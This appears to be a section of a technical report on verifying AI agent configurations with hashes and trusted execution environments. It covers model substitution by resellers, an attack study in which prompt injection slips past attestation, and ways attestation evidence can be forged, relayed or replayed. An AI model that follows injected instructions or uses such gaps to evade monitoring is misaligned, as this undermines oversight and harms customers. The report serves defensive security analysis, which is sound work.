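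Retrieved documents vary more in how well they suit measurement. The company's returns policy changes rarely, so someone can approve its hash as they would a prompt's. If a product catalogue changes daily, the company can approve each day's snapshot or only the process that produces it. No one approves customers' emails or web pages before they arrive. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* includes the user's input and the result in the evidence its system produces after a run, so an investigator can later establish what the agent read.

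### Models behind another company's API

Everything said so far about weights assumes that the email company has the file. If it rents a model through an API (a connection through which its software sends requests to the provider's servers), it never receives the weights, so it can't hash them and can only record the model's name. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives an example of a hashed tool-request record that lists the model as the text "GPT 5.3". The hash would reveal any later change to that text, but the record would look the same if the provider ran different weights under that name.

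How much a model name guarantees depends on the provider's rules. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed set of weights, although some older models also have aliases that point to the latest dated version. OpenAI pointed its chat-latest alias to a new model in June, August and October 2026. For R1 to be meaningful, the company should avoid providers' aliases.

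A model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change under the same model ID, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. The effects can also be larger. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood images. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations.

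A request that names one model can get an answer from another. Several of Anthropic's models have classifiers that decline certain requests, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how API customers can have a different model answer instead. The response names the model that answered. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute. In its own apps, where this switching is on by default, Anthropic also checks memory, files and web search results, so a document the user has never read can determine which model replies.

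This affected independent testers in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the evaluation company Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks. Testers who used Anthropic's programming agent had to search separate log entries to find out which model produced each answer. An email company that allows such switching should approve every possible substitute and check the model name on each reply.

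Users must take the provider's word for all of these names, and some intermediaries may not be trustworthy. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 24 model endpoints sold by three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a test that tries to identify a model from its answers. On a set of medical exam questions, accuracy was about 37% for what was sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The researchers caution that such identification is probabilistic, and their results do not extend to official providers. A seller who substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests is harder to catch because, as *API-TAIL* (2026) notes, no single response reveals the substitution and an auditor needs statistical tests over many responses.

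The company could avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on its own machines. It could also ask the provider for hardware-signed evidence, but *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* describes this as mostly unavailable for hosted models. If it can do neither, it should reword R1 to match what it can check: "the provider reports the approved model ID for every reply."

### How many attacks configuration checks stop

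In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Viet Nguyen and Mohammad Husain measured what checks on the model, tools and prompt add to other defences. They simulated eight organisations resembling universities. Each had the same team of five agents, for admissions, financial aid, student records, advising and contact with other organisations. Every request passed through a monitor with five parts:

- Identity: the requester must sign the request with its private key.
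- Trust: the requester needs a valid certificate from an organisation that the others accept.
- Attestation: this is the comparison of model, tools and prompt with approved values. The only tool it covers is a web search.
- Policy: code checks each database operation and refuses writes to another organisation's records, repeated transactions and bulk reads of financial aid data.
- Accountability: a signed log records each allowed action. This part blocks nothing.

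The researchers devised 14 attacks. They planned 75 trials per attack, running each of five wordings three times on each of five models. They repeated the trials as they added the four blocking parts one by one. A panel of five judge models voted on whether each attack had failed, either because the monitor blocked it or because the agent refused. The table gives the percentage of attacks that failed.

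| Attack | No checks | Identity, trust and attestation | With policy added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the model | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned version | 79 | 100 | 100 |
| Someone adds a directive to the system prompt | 27 | 100 | 100 |
| Someone resubmits a processed transaction | 15 | 15 | 75 |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15 | 16 | 71 |
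| Text in the data contains hostile instructions | 51 | 52 | 52 |
| Average of all 14 attacks | 43 | 76 | 84 |

The replaced model is the clearest case for attestation because nothing in the conversation revealed the switch. The substitute, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did its job, and every attempt to substitute it succeeded until the monitor compared the models. The agents completed 91% of legitimate tasks without the monitor and 92% with it, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request, mostly to verify signatures.

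The scores of 100% are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers swapped the model, and the monitor compared the model in use with the approved one, so any working comparison would almost certainly detect the swap. No attacker tried to deceive the monitor, which ran in the same process as the agents. Some of the agents used GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, whose weights are not public, so for those agents the monitor can only have compared model names. It identified the web search tool by its module and function names, and would presumably have accepted a poisoned function with the same names.

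Nguyen and Husain also released a package that has the calling agent's host send a signed report of its configuration to the other organisation. They acknowledge that a compromised host can falsify this report, a weakness hardware signing is meant to address. Their attack results come from the simulation, not the package.

The average of 84% deserves less weight than the individual rows because it depends on which attacks the researchers chose, and they designed three of the 14 to test attestation. For three attacks, including the altered prompt, they ran only the trials without checks and those with the check that should stop the attack, and inferred the remaining values. On the 11 attacks they ran under every condition, the average rose from 40% to 80%. Some scores changed by 10 to 25 points when no check was relevant to them, and the researchers treat these changes as noise.

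The five models were old or small by late 2026, and current models might refuse more of these attacks or carry them out more competently. Either difference would affect the scores without checks much more than the results for attacks that code stops before the model runs. Four of the five judges were also among the models under test, although the panel agreed on 96% of its votes. The timing excludes hardware signing and the prompt hash, though the hash would add little time.

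### Why prompt injection passes the check

The attack that attestation barely affected was a prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the agent reads as part of its work. Here, a student's advising notes contained a hidden instruction to output a particular code. The attack's success depended on the model. Two of the five models never resisted it, while another resisted it 93% of the time.

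Suppose an attacker wants instance 614 to forward customers' orders to a stranger. If he adds that instruction to the system prompt, the hash changes and the check for R2 fails. If he sends it in an email, the instance still has the approved weights, prompt, tools and harness, so the measurements *m₁, …, mₙ* do not change. The model receives the prompt and the email together as one sequence of tokens and may follow instructions from either, as it could when the company approved it.

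Hashing the email as well would not fix this. *A2AS* (2025) proposes computing a hash for each input from its content, origin and other details, so that the harness can reject text that someone has altered in transit. But the attacker's email does come from the address it claims, and nobody has altered it. The company also has no approved hash to compare it with, because it can't approve an email before a customer writes it.

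Rules on actions can limit the damage because they apply regardless of what the model has read. The rule that an instance may email only the customer whose record it has read would stop it from emailing the orders to the stranger, but not from following an injected instruction to promise that customer a refund.

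## Rooting the evidence in hardware

A hash is only as trustworthy as the program that computes it. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, an intruder who took over the agents' process could have made the monitor report anything. A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids this problem because the processor's hardware and firmware do the measuring and signing.

Commercial TEEs isolate different amounts of software. Intel's SGX protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so ordinary applications can run inside it with little change. Cloud companies sell these as confidential virtual machines. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves rely on Amazon's own hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The evidence takes roughly the same path in all of these products.

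### From power-on to verdict

A computer starts in stages. A small program in read-only memory starts the firmware, the firmware starts a bootloader, the bootloader starts the operating system's kernel, and the kernel runs applications. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes a measured boot, where the machine adds a hash of each stage to a special register *R*:

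*R* ← Hash(*R*, Hash(next stage)).

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value. A tampered kernel therefore cannot remove its own hash, which was added to the register before the kernel ran.

For a confidential virtual machine, the hardware measures the memory contents at launch. That covers the kernel and the first programs, but the email company also wants the weights, system prompt, tools and filter settings in the evidence. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, addresses this by including a configuration file and a small boot program in the launch measurement. The boot program runs first, enforces what the file requires, and adds the results to the signed report. The email company could list its approved hashes in such a file, and the boot program would refuse to start the harness if any component differed. The file would also have to list the settings.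 Gloria Z reports that when the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI system, it put heavy emphasis on unmeasured inputs such as environment variables and start-up options.

The manufacturer fuses a unique secret into each chip, and the chip uses it to certify the attestation keys that sign reports. Each certificate chains to the manufacturer's root key, which is the verifier's trust anchor. The processor's memory encryption hides a program's data from the machine's operator, but not which parts of memory the program uses.

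Jin and colleagues show that a signed document from a Nitro Enclave contains a hash of the whole software image, a separate hash of the application code, a time stamp, the certificates up to Amazon's root, and up to 512 bytes that the program inside can fill in. Many emails are too long to fit in those 512 bytes, but a SHA-256 hash of the message and the reply, *d* = Hash(*x, r*), takes only 32.

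The verifier checks the signature and the measurement as in the exchange with instance 614. It then computes its own hash of the message and reply and compares it with *d*. A match shows that the document belongs to this exchange.

The measurement check is only as reliable as the reference value. A customer who gets that value from the agent's developer is trusting the developer's account of what the program does. If the source code is public, she can compute the value herself by compiling the code and hashing the result, provided that the same source always compiles to an identical file. Gloria Z notes that most software doesn't yet compile this way. The usual substitute is a build service, such as GitHub Actions, that compiles the program and signs a statement of which source it used, but the customer then has to trust the build service too.

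The last check can also prove less than it seems to. In the version Jin and colleagues built for chat, the signed hash covers the reply but not the message it answers. An email that says only "Yes, we will refund you in full" would carry a valid proof no matter which question it answered.

### What a confidential GPU adds

Large models run on GPUs, separate processors with their own memory, which the CPU's protection does not cover. If instance 614's harness ran in a confidential virtual machine but its model ran on an ordinary GPU, whoever controlled the server might read or change the model's weights and the customers' emails in the GPU's memory.

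NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode to prevent this. The GPU has its own identity key and measures its own firmware when it starts, and the CPU and GPU encrypt the traffic between them. The verifier then has to check evidence from both processors. Intel's service can handle both, which Intel calls composite attestation. It checks the CPU's evidence itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to a service that NVIDIA runs, and includes NVIDIA's signed result in its own. NVIDIA also supplies the reference values for its GPUs and reports whether their certificates are still valid. A company that uses these services therefore relies on NVIDIA for the chip, the list of acceptable firmware and the verdict on the GPU's evidence.

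The GPU's evidence does not appear to identify the model. A user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists only measurements of the driver and the start-up firmware. For R1, software in the confidential virtual machine would still have to hash the weights before it sends them to the GPU.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how to use the evidence to control whether a model can start. The model's weights are stored encrypted, and the virtual machine sends its evidence to a key broker, a separate service that releases the decryption key only if the evidence passes.

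NVIDIA designed this for developers who want to keep their weights secret on other people's servers. It does not satisfy R1 by itself, because a server that fails the check could still load a different, publicly available model. The email company therefore also has to withhold something every instance needs, such as access to the mail server. NVIDIA lists other risks the design leaves open, including flaws in the application, an operator who shuts the work down, and network connections between applications.

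### A guardrail around a private agent

*Proof-of-Guardrail*, which Jin and colleagues presented at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, applies the procedure to a working agent. Their project page describes a hypothetical financial assistant from a company called ALICE. ALICE advertises the assistant's answers as fact-checked, but has switched off the fact checker and told the model to encourage people to buy ALICE shares. Customers cannot detect this, and even an honest company might refuse to reassure them by publishing its prompts.

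The software has two parts, a public wrapper program and the developer's private agent. The wrapper contains the guardrail and its settings, and the trusted execution environment (TEE) loads and measures it. The wrapper then loads the agent, which is not measured. The agent can reach a model only through a small server inside the wrapper, so its inputs, tool calls and outputs all pass through the guardrail.

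The design was tested on a Nitro Enclave with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run tools and chat on Telegram, using GPT-5.1 as the model. The guardrails were Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a program that picks out factual claims and checks them by web search.

The researchers also changed a random byte of the signed document in each of 100 tampering trials, and the document failed the signature check every time. Correct hashing and signing guarantee this result and those of the earlier trials, which made 10 changes to the guardrail's code and 100 to replies, so the trials mainly show that the researchers implemented both properly. The trials did not include an attack on the hardware or an attempt to get around the guardrail from inside.

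Llama Guard ran outside the enclave, on a service the wrapper called over the internet, so the measurement covers the code that requests a classification but not the classifier's weights. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the genuine service, but Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust what runs there. The email company faces the same choice about R1 when it rents a model.

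The TEE slowed every step by about 25 to 38%.

| Step | Without the TEE | With the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Writing a reply (chat messages) | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Writing a reply (factual questions) | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |
| Producing the signed document | none | 98 ms | |
| Verifying it | none | 5 ms | |

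The researchers attribute the delay to encryption and to the relays that carry the enclave's network traffic. Reply times varied a lot, so the percentages are rough. With the content filter, an attested reply took about one second longer in total, which someone waiting for an email would be unlikely to notice.

Cost is a bigger obstacle for a fleet. The machine with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw. If each of the 1,000 email instances had its own machine, the company would pay about $1.68 million a year instead of $91,000. The enclave needs a larger machine because it holds all of the guardrail's software, including a Linux kernel, in memory. The company could pay less by putting several instances on each machine. These prices exclude the model, which the company pays for either way.

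The value of the proof also depends on the guardrail's accuracy. Researchers often summarise a filter's accuracy with its F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of flagged messages that are really unsafe and recall *R* is the share of unsafe messages that the filter flags. For unsafe material, Llama Guard had the 54% recall mentioned earlier and 59% precision, giving an F1 score of 0.56. At those rates, the filter would also flag about 38 harmless messages for every 54 unsafe ones it caught. Unsafe messages are probably much rarer in customer service than in the test data, so a larger share of the flagged emails would be harmless. Loki did better, with an F1 score of 0.76 on false claims.

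Because guardrails make such errors, Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof of execution as proof of safety. The guardrail's code has to be public so that people can check its hash, but this also lets a dishonest developer like ALICE study it and rewrite the private prompt until misleading answers get through. The researchers suggest that customers insist on guardrails that the research community has already tested.

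An unmeasured agent is more dangerous if it can run code. If the private agent can execute commands inside the same enclave, it might switch off the guardrail or obtain a signature on a reply that bypassed the guardrail. The evidence would still show the approved measurement, because the TEE measures the wrapper when it loads. Jin and colleagues address this by letting the developer supply only text, such as prompts, and no programs. Any code the agent needs must then be part of the measured wrapper or run somewhere else.

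The email company has less reason to accept this risk because its supervisor checks the company's own agents and nothing has to stay private. The company can measure the agent along with the guardrail, and must do so anyway for R2 and R3.

### The trusted computing base

A supervisor who accepts evidence from instance 614 relies on all of the following.

| Component | What it has to do | What happens if it fails |
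|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Design the isolation correctly and keep its root keys secret | Someone with the keys can sign evidence for a machine that does not exist |
| Firmware | Measure and isolate software as the chip maker intended | An intruder may forge evidence using software alone |
| Cloud provider | Keep strangers away from the hardware and, on Nitro, measure the software and protect the signing keys | Someone inside the data centre can attack the chip |
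| Measured program | Apply the guardrail, sandbox and other rules without errors | The evidence is genuine, but the instance breaks its requirements |

The products differ most in the cloud provider's role. On Nitro, Amazon runs the hypervisor and Amazon's certificate is the trust anchor, so the evidence does not protect against Amazon. TDX and SEV-SNP are supposed to protect a customer even if the provider's software is hostile, but the provider still has physical possession of the machine.

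Firmware flaws can defeat that protection. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes one that ETH Zurich researchers reported. According to Tom's Hardware, the flaw let a malicious cloud host read a customer's protected memory and forge attestation reports without touching the hardware, and the researchers' exploit worked every time. AMD released fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025 and disclosed the flaw in April 2026.

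AMD also published the lowest firmware version that contains the fix for each processor. Attestation reports include the machine's firmware version, so the email company's verifier can reject evidence from older firmware. A verifier that compares only the prompt, tools and weights would keep accepting evidence from vulnerable machines. Gloria Z argues that auditors should treat an old version as insecure as soon as a fix exists. This requires someone at the company to follow these announcements and update the reference values.

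The measured program is the part that the company controls. A confidential virtual machine contains a complete operating system, and an intruder who compromises its kernel after launch can change other programs without changing the launch measurement. Designers of private AI services therefore remove whatever the application doesn't need, such as remote login and tools for installing software.

### What physical access changes

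In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat current TEEs. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, though they also needed control of its operating system. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a set-up.

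An attacker with an extracted key can sign any measurements on any computer, and the signature check will pass because the key is genuine. The researchers ran GPU work with no protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by relaying evidence from a GPU in a different computer. Binding evidence to one instance is meant to prevent this kind of relaying. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted secret keys belonging to software in a protected virtual machine, which breaks confidentiality but is not the same as obtaining AMD's attestation key.

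Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks like this one are outside what they had promised to prevent. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no mitigation. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against.

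The vendors are right about their specifications, but Schneier's complaint applies to how many people use the products. Chuang and colleagues point out that the makers designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator provides physical security, but many applications use them so that nobody has to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks, for example, let anyone anywhere join with a machine that passes attestation.

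A software update will not fix the processors already in use. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the memory encryption in this way, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Some operators have begun to verify where a machine is, or to accept only listed processors in buildings known to be secure. After two earlier physical attacks in 2025, Intel told relying parties to find out how well the machines they trust are protected, and said that owners can use the machines' certificates to show which ones they control. A memory-integrity mode on Intel's newer server chips adds protection against one of those two attacks.

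AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) concerns a different flaw, in which a physical attack could let someone run their own code on the security processor, the part of the chip that manages SEV-SNP. AMD considered this out of scope too, but made an exception and began releasing firmware fixes in November 2025 as an extra precaution.

How much this matters to the email company depends on who might want to deceive it. If it runs its own servers and worries about intruders on the network, a physical attack is a remote concern, and prompt firmware updates do more good. If it rents machines from a large cloud provider, it relies on that provider's locks, cameras and staff vetting. That may be reasonable, but the company should recognize that it is trusting the provider for protection the chip does not guarantee.

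The evidence is much weaker when the party proving its compliance owns the machine. If a regulator wants proof that a company runs the approved filter, and the servers are in the company's basement, the company has the access, the time and perhaps the motive to extract a signing key. The regulator would need some control over the building, such as inspections or a requirement to use an independent data centre, before it could rely much on the signatures.

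### Whether AI oversight should rely on these chips

Gloria Z wrote her analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. She argues that TEEs could let regulators check how a company handles requests without reading anyone's conversations. A rule might require that every request pass through a safety filter and every run leave a log entry. An auditor would read the code once, then verify that each machine runs it, much as a customer's app does. Users' messages would stay encrypted outside the TEE.

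She also makes a practical case for TEEs. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a particular model produced an output, don't depend on trusted hardware, but they slow the model down by several orders of magnitude. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil already use TEEs to sell private AI services, so companies have a commercial reason to improve the technology that regulators would need.

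Her main reservation is about the root keys. Anyone with a manufacturer's signing authority can certify false evidence without having a chip, and outsiders cannot check how the manufacturer generated or guarded its keys. A government might pressure a chip maker based in its own country. She suggests requiring keys from several parties and favours open chip designs such as OpenTitan, which outsiders can inspect. Even with open designs, the factory and supply chain are hard to check, and she regards key provenance as a problem with no settled solution.

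Evidence from one virtual machine also doesn't cover the rest of the computer. The operator could start a second virtual machine with a different model and no filter, and the evidence from the first would not change. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator hid 1% of that capacity, it could perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, in about 100 days. At the email company, all 1,000 instances could supply valid evidence while another ran undetected.

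Other critics object to TEEs even when they work well. Manufacturers have long used similar hardware to enforce copy protection and to stop owners from running unapproved software. If every AI chip had to attest that it was running approved software, whoever wrote the approved list would control what people could run. These critics also expect governments to remove the privacy protections from monitoring, because doing so would be a small step. Gloria Z agrees that mass surveillance would be among the worst outcomes, but replies that the same evidence could show whether a government was misusing AI. That would help only if someone outside the government could demand the evidence and read the code. The critics' objection has little force against the email company, which owns the servers and writes its own reference values, but much more against a law that sets those values for everybody.

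Naci Cankaya, also at MIRI, thinks rival states should stop looking for a chip that both can trust. His working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites research in which altering only a chip's chemical doping created a fault that was nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. It also notes that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

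His alternative has simple devices copy the network traffic of AI servers and send the inspecting side only hashes of it, while the operator keeps the data. Later the inspecting side picks random samples, and each side checks them on its own computers in a sealed environment inside the operator's facility, partly by rerunning the work. A result leaves that environment only if both sides agree. The parts that both sides must trust are mostly optical, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

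The two MIRI papers differ mainly on whether outsiders can ever verify a complex chip well enough. Gloria Z thinks open designs and years of testing could make that possible, at least for many uses, while Cankaya doubts that anyone can prove a chip has no hidden fault. Both also want safeguards around the building. Cankaya's system is still a draft, published to attract criticism, and it needs continuous physical monitoring and the operator's cooperation. He hopes to keep its cost below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%.

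## Tying the evidence to each instance and admitting it

The 1,000 email instances run the same approved configuration, so their measurements should all be identical. That makes it hard for the verifier to tell which instance produced the evidence it received. If the company's checking service requests evidence from instance 614, every hash would match even if the service received genuine evidence from instance 615, or evidence that instance 614 signed last week, before someone changed its prompt.

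Security researchers distinguish several versions of this problem. In a replay attack, the attacker presents old evidence. In a relay attack, the attacker passes the verifier's request to a genuine instance and presents the answer as their own. In a diversion attack, the attacker connects the verifier to a machine other than the intended one. That machine may run approved software and give valid evidence about itself, but it could be somewhere an intruder can tamper with the hardware.

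### What to include in the evidence

Instance 614 can use the part of the signed report that its own software fills in to tie its evidence to one moment, one key and one connection:

1. It generates a new key pair inside the TEE and keeps the private key there.
2. It opens an encrypted connection to the verifier. Both ends compute a value *c* from the connection's secret keys, which nobody else has.
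3. It receives the verifier's nonce *N* and computes *b* = Hash(*N*, *pk*, *c*), where *pk* is its public key. The TEE signs *b* together with the measurements.
4. The verifier computes *b* from the nonce it sent, the public key it received and its own copy of *c*. If the two values differ, it rejects the evidence.

| Input | What a match shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce *N* | The TEE signed after the verifier sent *N* | An attacker may have passed *N* to another genuine instance |
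| Public key *pk* | The attested instance vouched for this key | An attacker may have stolen the private key |
| Connection value *c* | The attested instance is at the other end of this connection | The instance may change after it signs |

The connection value stops a relay because an attacker in the middle has one connection with the verifier and another with instance 614. The two connections have different secret keys, so the *c* in the evidence does not match the verifier's.

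None of these inputs shows which machine the instance is on. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two protocols, one of them Intel's, that replace the server's usual certificate with attestation evidence. The client then learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is, so its connection can be diverted to someone else's server. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF, recommends keeping ordinary authentication alongside attestation. It also calls for the evidence to include an identifier that the infrastructure provider gave the machine.

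### The flaw in attested TLS

Several products left out the connection value. They used attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server choose secret numbers *x* and *y* and send each other *gˣ* and *gʸ*. Both can then compute the shared secret *gˣʸ*, but an eavesdropper cannot. The server sends its certificate and signs a record of the handshake, and the two sides derive the keys that encrypt their data. To avoid an extra exchange of messages, these products put the evidence in the server's certificate, so the client checks it during the handshake.

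*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) tested seven versions of this design with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. The modeled attacker controls the network and may also have the temporary private key of a genuine instance. The versions differed in what the evidence included: a nonce, the server's public key, a value derived from the client's first message, or a combination of these.

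The researchers checked whether each version satisfied the following condition for all evidence *e* and all secrets *s* and *t*:

client accepts *e* on a connection with secret *s*, and server issues *e* on a connection with secret *t* ⟹ *s* = *t*.

They applied it to three secrets of increasing strength: the shared secret *gˣʸ*, the key that encrypts the end of the handshake, and the key that encrypts the data sent afterwards. None of the seven versions prevented relay attacks. If the evidence includes only a nonce, an attacker can pass the nonce to a genuine instance and return the result. If the evidence also includes the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key.

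A better design could tie the evidence to the handshake key, but the client has not yet authenticated the server when the two sides derive that key. Tying the evidence to the data key appears impossible during the handshake, because the data key depends on the whole handshake, including the certificate that contains the evidence. The evidence would have to include a value that depends on the evidence itself.

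*CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) records the flaw in Cocos AI, a system for private computation on shared data. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-33697 in the CVE Program's public catalogue of security flaws, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. It affects versions 0.4.0 through 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. The attacker must first extract the instance's temporary private key, through physical access or leaks from the processor. When the entry appeared in March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

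That condition makes the attack difficult but still plausible, since Chuang and colleagues had already extracted keys from protected virtual machines. Cocos AI's engineers accepted the finding. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina wrote that their protocol was secure as long as the private key never left the TEE, but that a good design should not depend on that assumption alone. According to Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, version 0.9.0 ties the evidence to the handshake key.

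Binding also fails if the verifier does not check it properly. In August 2026, Cocos AI published two more advisories, each with a score of 9.1. One described a verifier that could accept evidence with an empty or missing field for the nonce and key.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) listed 14 published entries about such products by September. That number overstates how many separate flaws there are, because three entries describe the same Cocos AI flaw. Another concerns a product that failed to notice substituted software images, which seems to be a different problem. But the wider finding has changed what developers do. One IETF proposal was withdrawn by its authors in July, and Privasys moved its software to attestation after the handshake in September. The researchers consider products from Edgeless Systems and Meta still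 vulnerable.

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the fault lies in how these protocols join the evidence to a connection, and that the hardware still isolates programs and signs evidence correctly. He was responding to some headlines that said confidential computing itself was broken. He is an executive at Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but his description of the research is accurate, since the researchers assumed that the hardware's signatures were sound.

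They recommend attesting after the handshake, once the data key exists. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the two sides exchange evidence over the finished connection. This method has less evidence in its favor than there is against the one it would replace. Sardar's talk *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* described the method's formal analysis as still under way. Sardar had also recommended attestation inside the handshake as both secure and fast in an earlier conference abstract, so a proposal in this area can look sound until someone models it in detail.

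### The cost of fresh evidence

Attesting every connection takes time. Flashbots, which builds infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, measured the delay in *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance*. An Intel TDX machine on Google's cloud took about 39 milliseconds to produce evidence, and checking it took about 0.5 milliseconds. Requests did not run in parallel, so two took almost exactly twice as long as one. At that rate, 500 email instances on one host would need about 20 seconds to produce fresh evidence, which is acceptable if each keeps one connection open for hours.

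Flashbots needed to open many connections at once, but the queue for evidence slowed them down, so it put the evidence in a short-lived certificate that an instance can use for many connections. This made connections faster, but the evidence no longer included the verifier's nonce, so Flashbots acknowledges that a verifier cannot tell how old the evidence is.

Clients often reach a fleet of instances through a load balancer, which sends each new connection to whichever instance is free. A client that has checked instance 614 may reach instance 615 the next time it connects to the same address. Flashbots' *The Evolution of Remote Attested TLS* warns that one attested connection to a domain name doesn't make later connections to that name attested. The email company's verifier should therefore tie its verdict to the instance's key rather than the service's address.

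### Omega's shared platform

Starting a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent can take much more time and server capacity than producing the evidence. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* presents Omega, a system designed to avoid this overhead. AMD's technology allows only about 500 confidential virtual machines per host, and each took about 18 seconds to start in the paper's tests. The email company would need at least two hosts for its 1,000 instances, and starting them one at a time would take about five hours.

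To estimate the effect on a busy service, the researchers simulated 10,000 agents on 64 machines. They used the timing of about a million requests from 12 hours of traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud and assigned the requests to agents at random. With one confidential virtual machine per agent, the median delay before a request started was 1.8 seconds, and 1% of requests waited more than 38 seconds. The median was about 2 times as long as with containers, and the 99th percentile was about 22.5 times as long. Containers start faster but have no hardware protection from the cloud provider.

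Omega puts many agents in a single confidential virtual machine and uses the processor's privilege levels to separate the software inside it. A small monitor has the most privileges, the programs that manage the agents have fewer, and the agents have the fewest. An agent cannot read the managers' memory and can use the network only through them. The reported figures imply a start time of about 0.1 seconds per agent, and Omega's delays in the simulation were close to those of containers. The email instances run for a long time and start rarely, so they would gain less from fast starts than a service that starts a new agent for every request.

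The shared platform also makes attestation cheaper, through a method the researchers call differential attestation:

1. The platform starts with a measured boot and checks the GPU's evidence.
2. On first use, the user sends a nonce. The evidence that comes back includes this nonce, a hash of the GPU's evidence and a hash of a new public key. The user checks the evidence and uses the key to set up an encrypted channel.
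3. When an application runs for the first time, Omega measures its code, model, adapters and policy, and stores the results in protected memory.
4. For each request, Omega measures only the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored measurements and a new nonce in one signed report.

| What Omega attests | Average time | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 s | Once, then reused |
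| Model | 15.6 s | Once, then reused |
| Agent | 1.6 s | Once, then reused |
| Input and result | About 0.2 s | Every request |

Doing all of this would take 25.7 seconds per request, or about seven hours in total if each of the 1,000 email instances handled one request, one after another. Using the stored measurements would reduce the total to less than four minutes, assuming all the instances ran the same software on one platform.

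The researchers also modelled this protocol in Tamarin, a program with a similar purpose to ProVerif. They proved that a report can pass the user's check only if a genuine Omega system computed the result with the required components. The proof assumes that the hardware's own reports are sound and that stored measurements are still accurate. A component could change after Omega measures it, which is a reason to repeat checks during a run.

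Omega's savings require a larger trusted computing base. With separate virtual machines, the hardware measures each instance's software directly, whereas in Omega it measures the platform, and the platform's software measures the agents. An intruder who compromised that software could produce false evidence for every agent on the platform. The prototype did not yet use the processor's privilege levels or the measured boot. The Omega paper estimates that the privilege levels would slow a task by at most 0.03%, but its tests don't show how well the isolation works.

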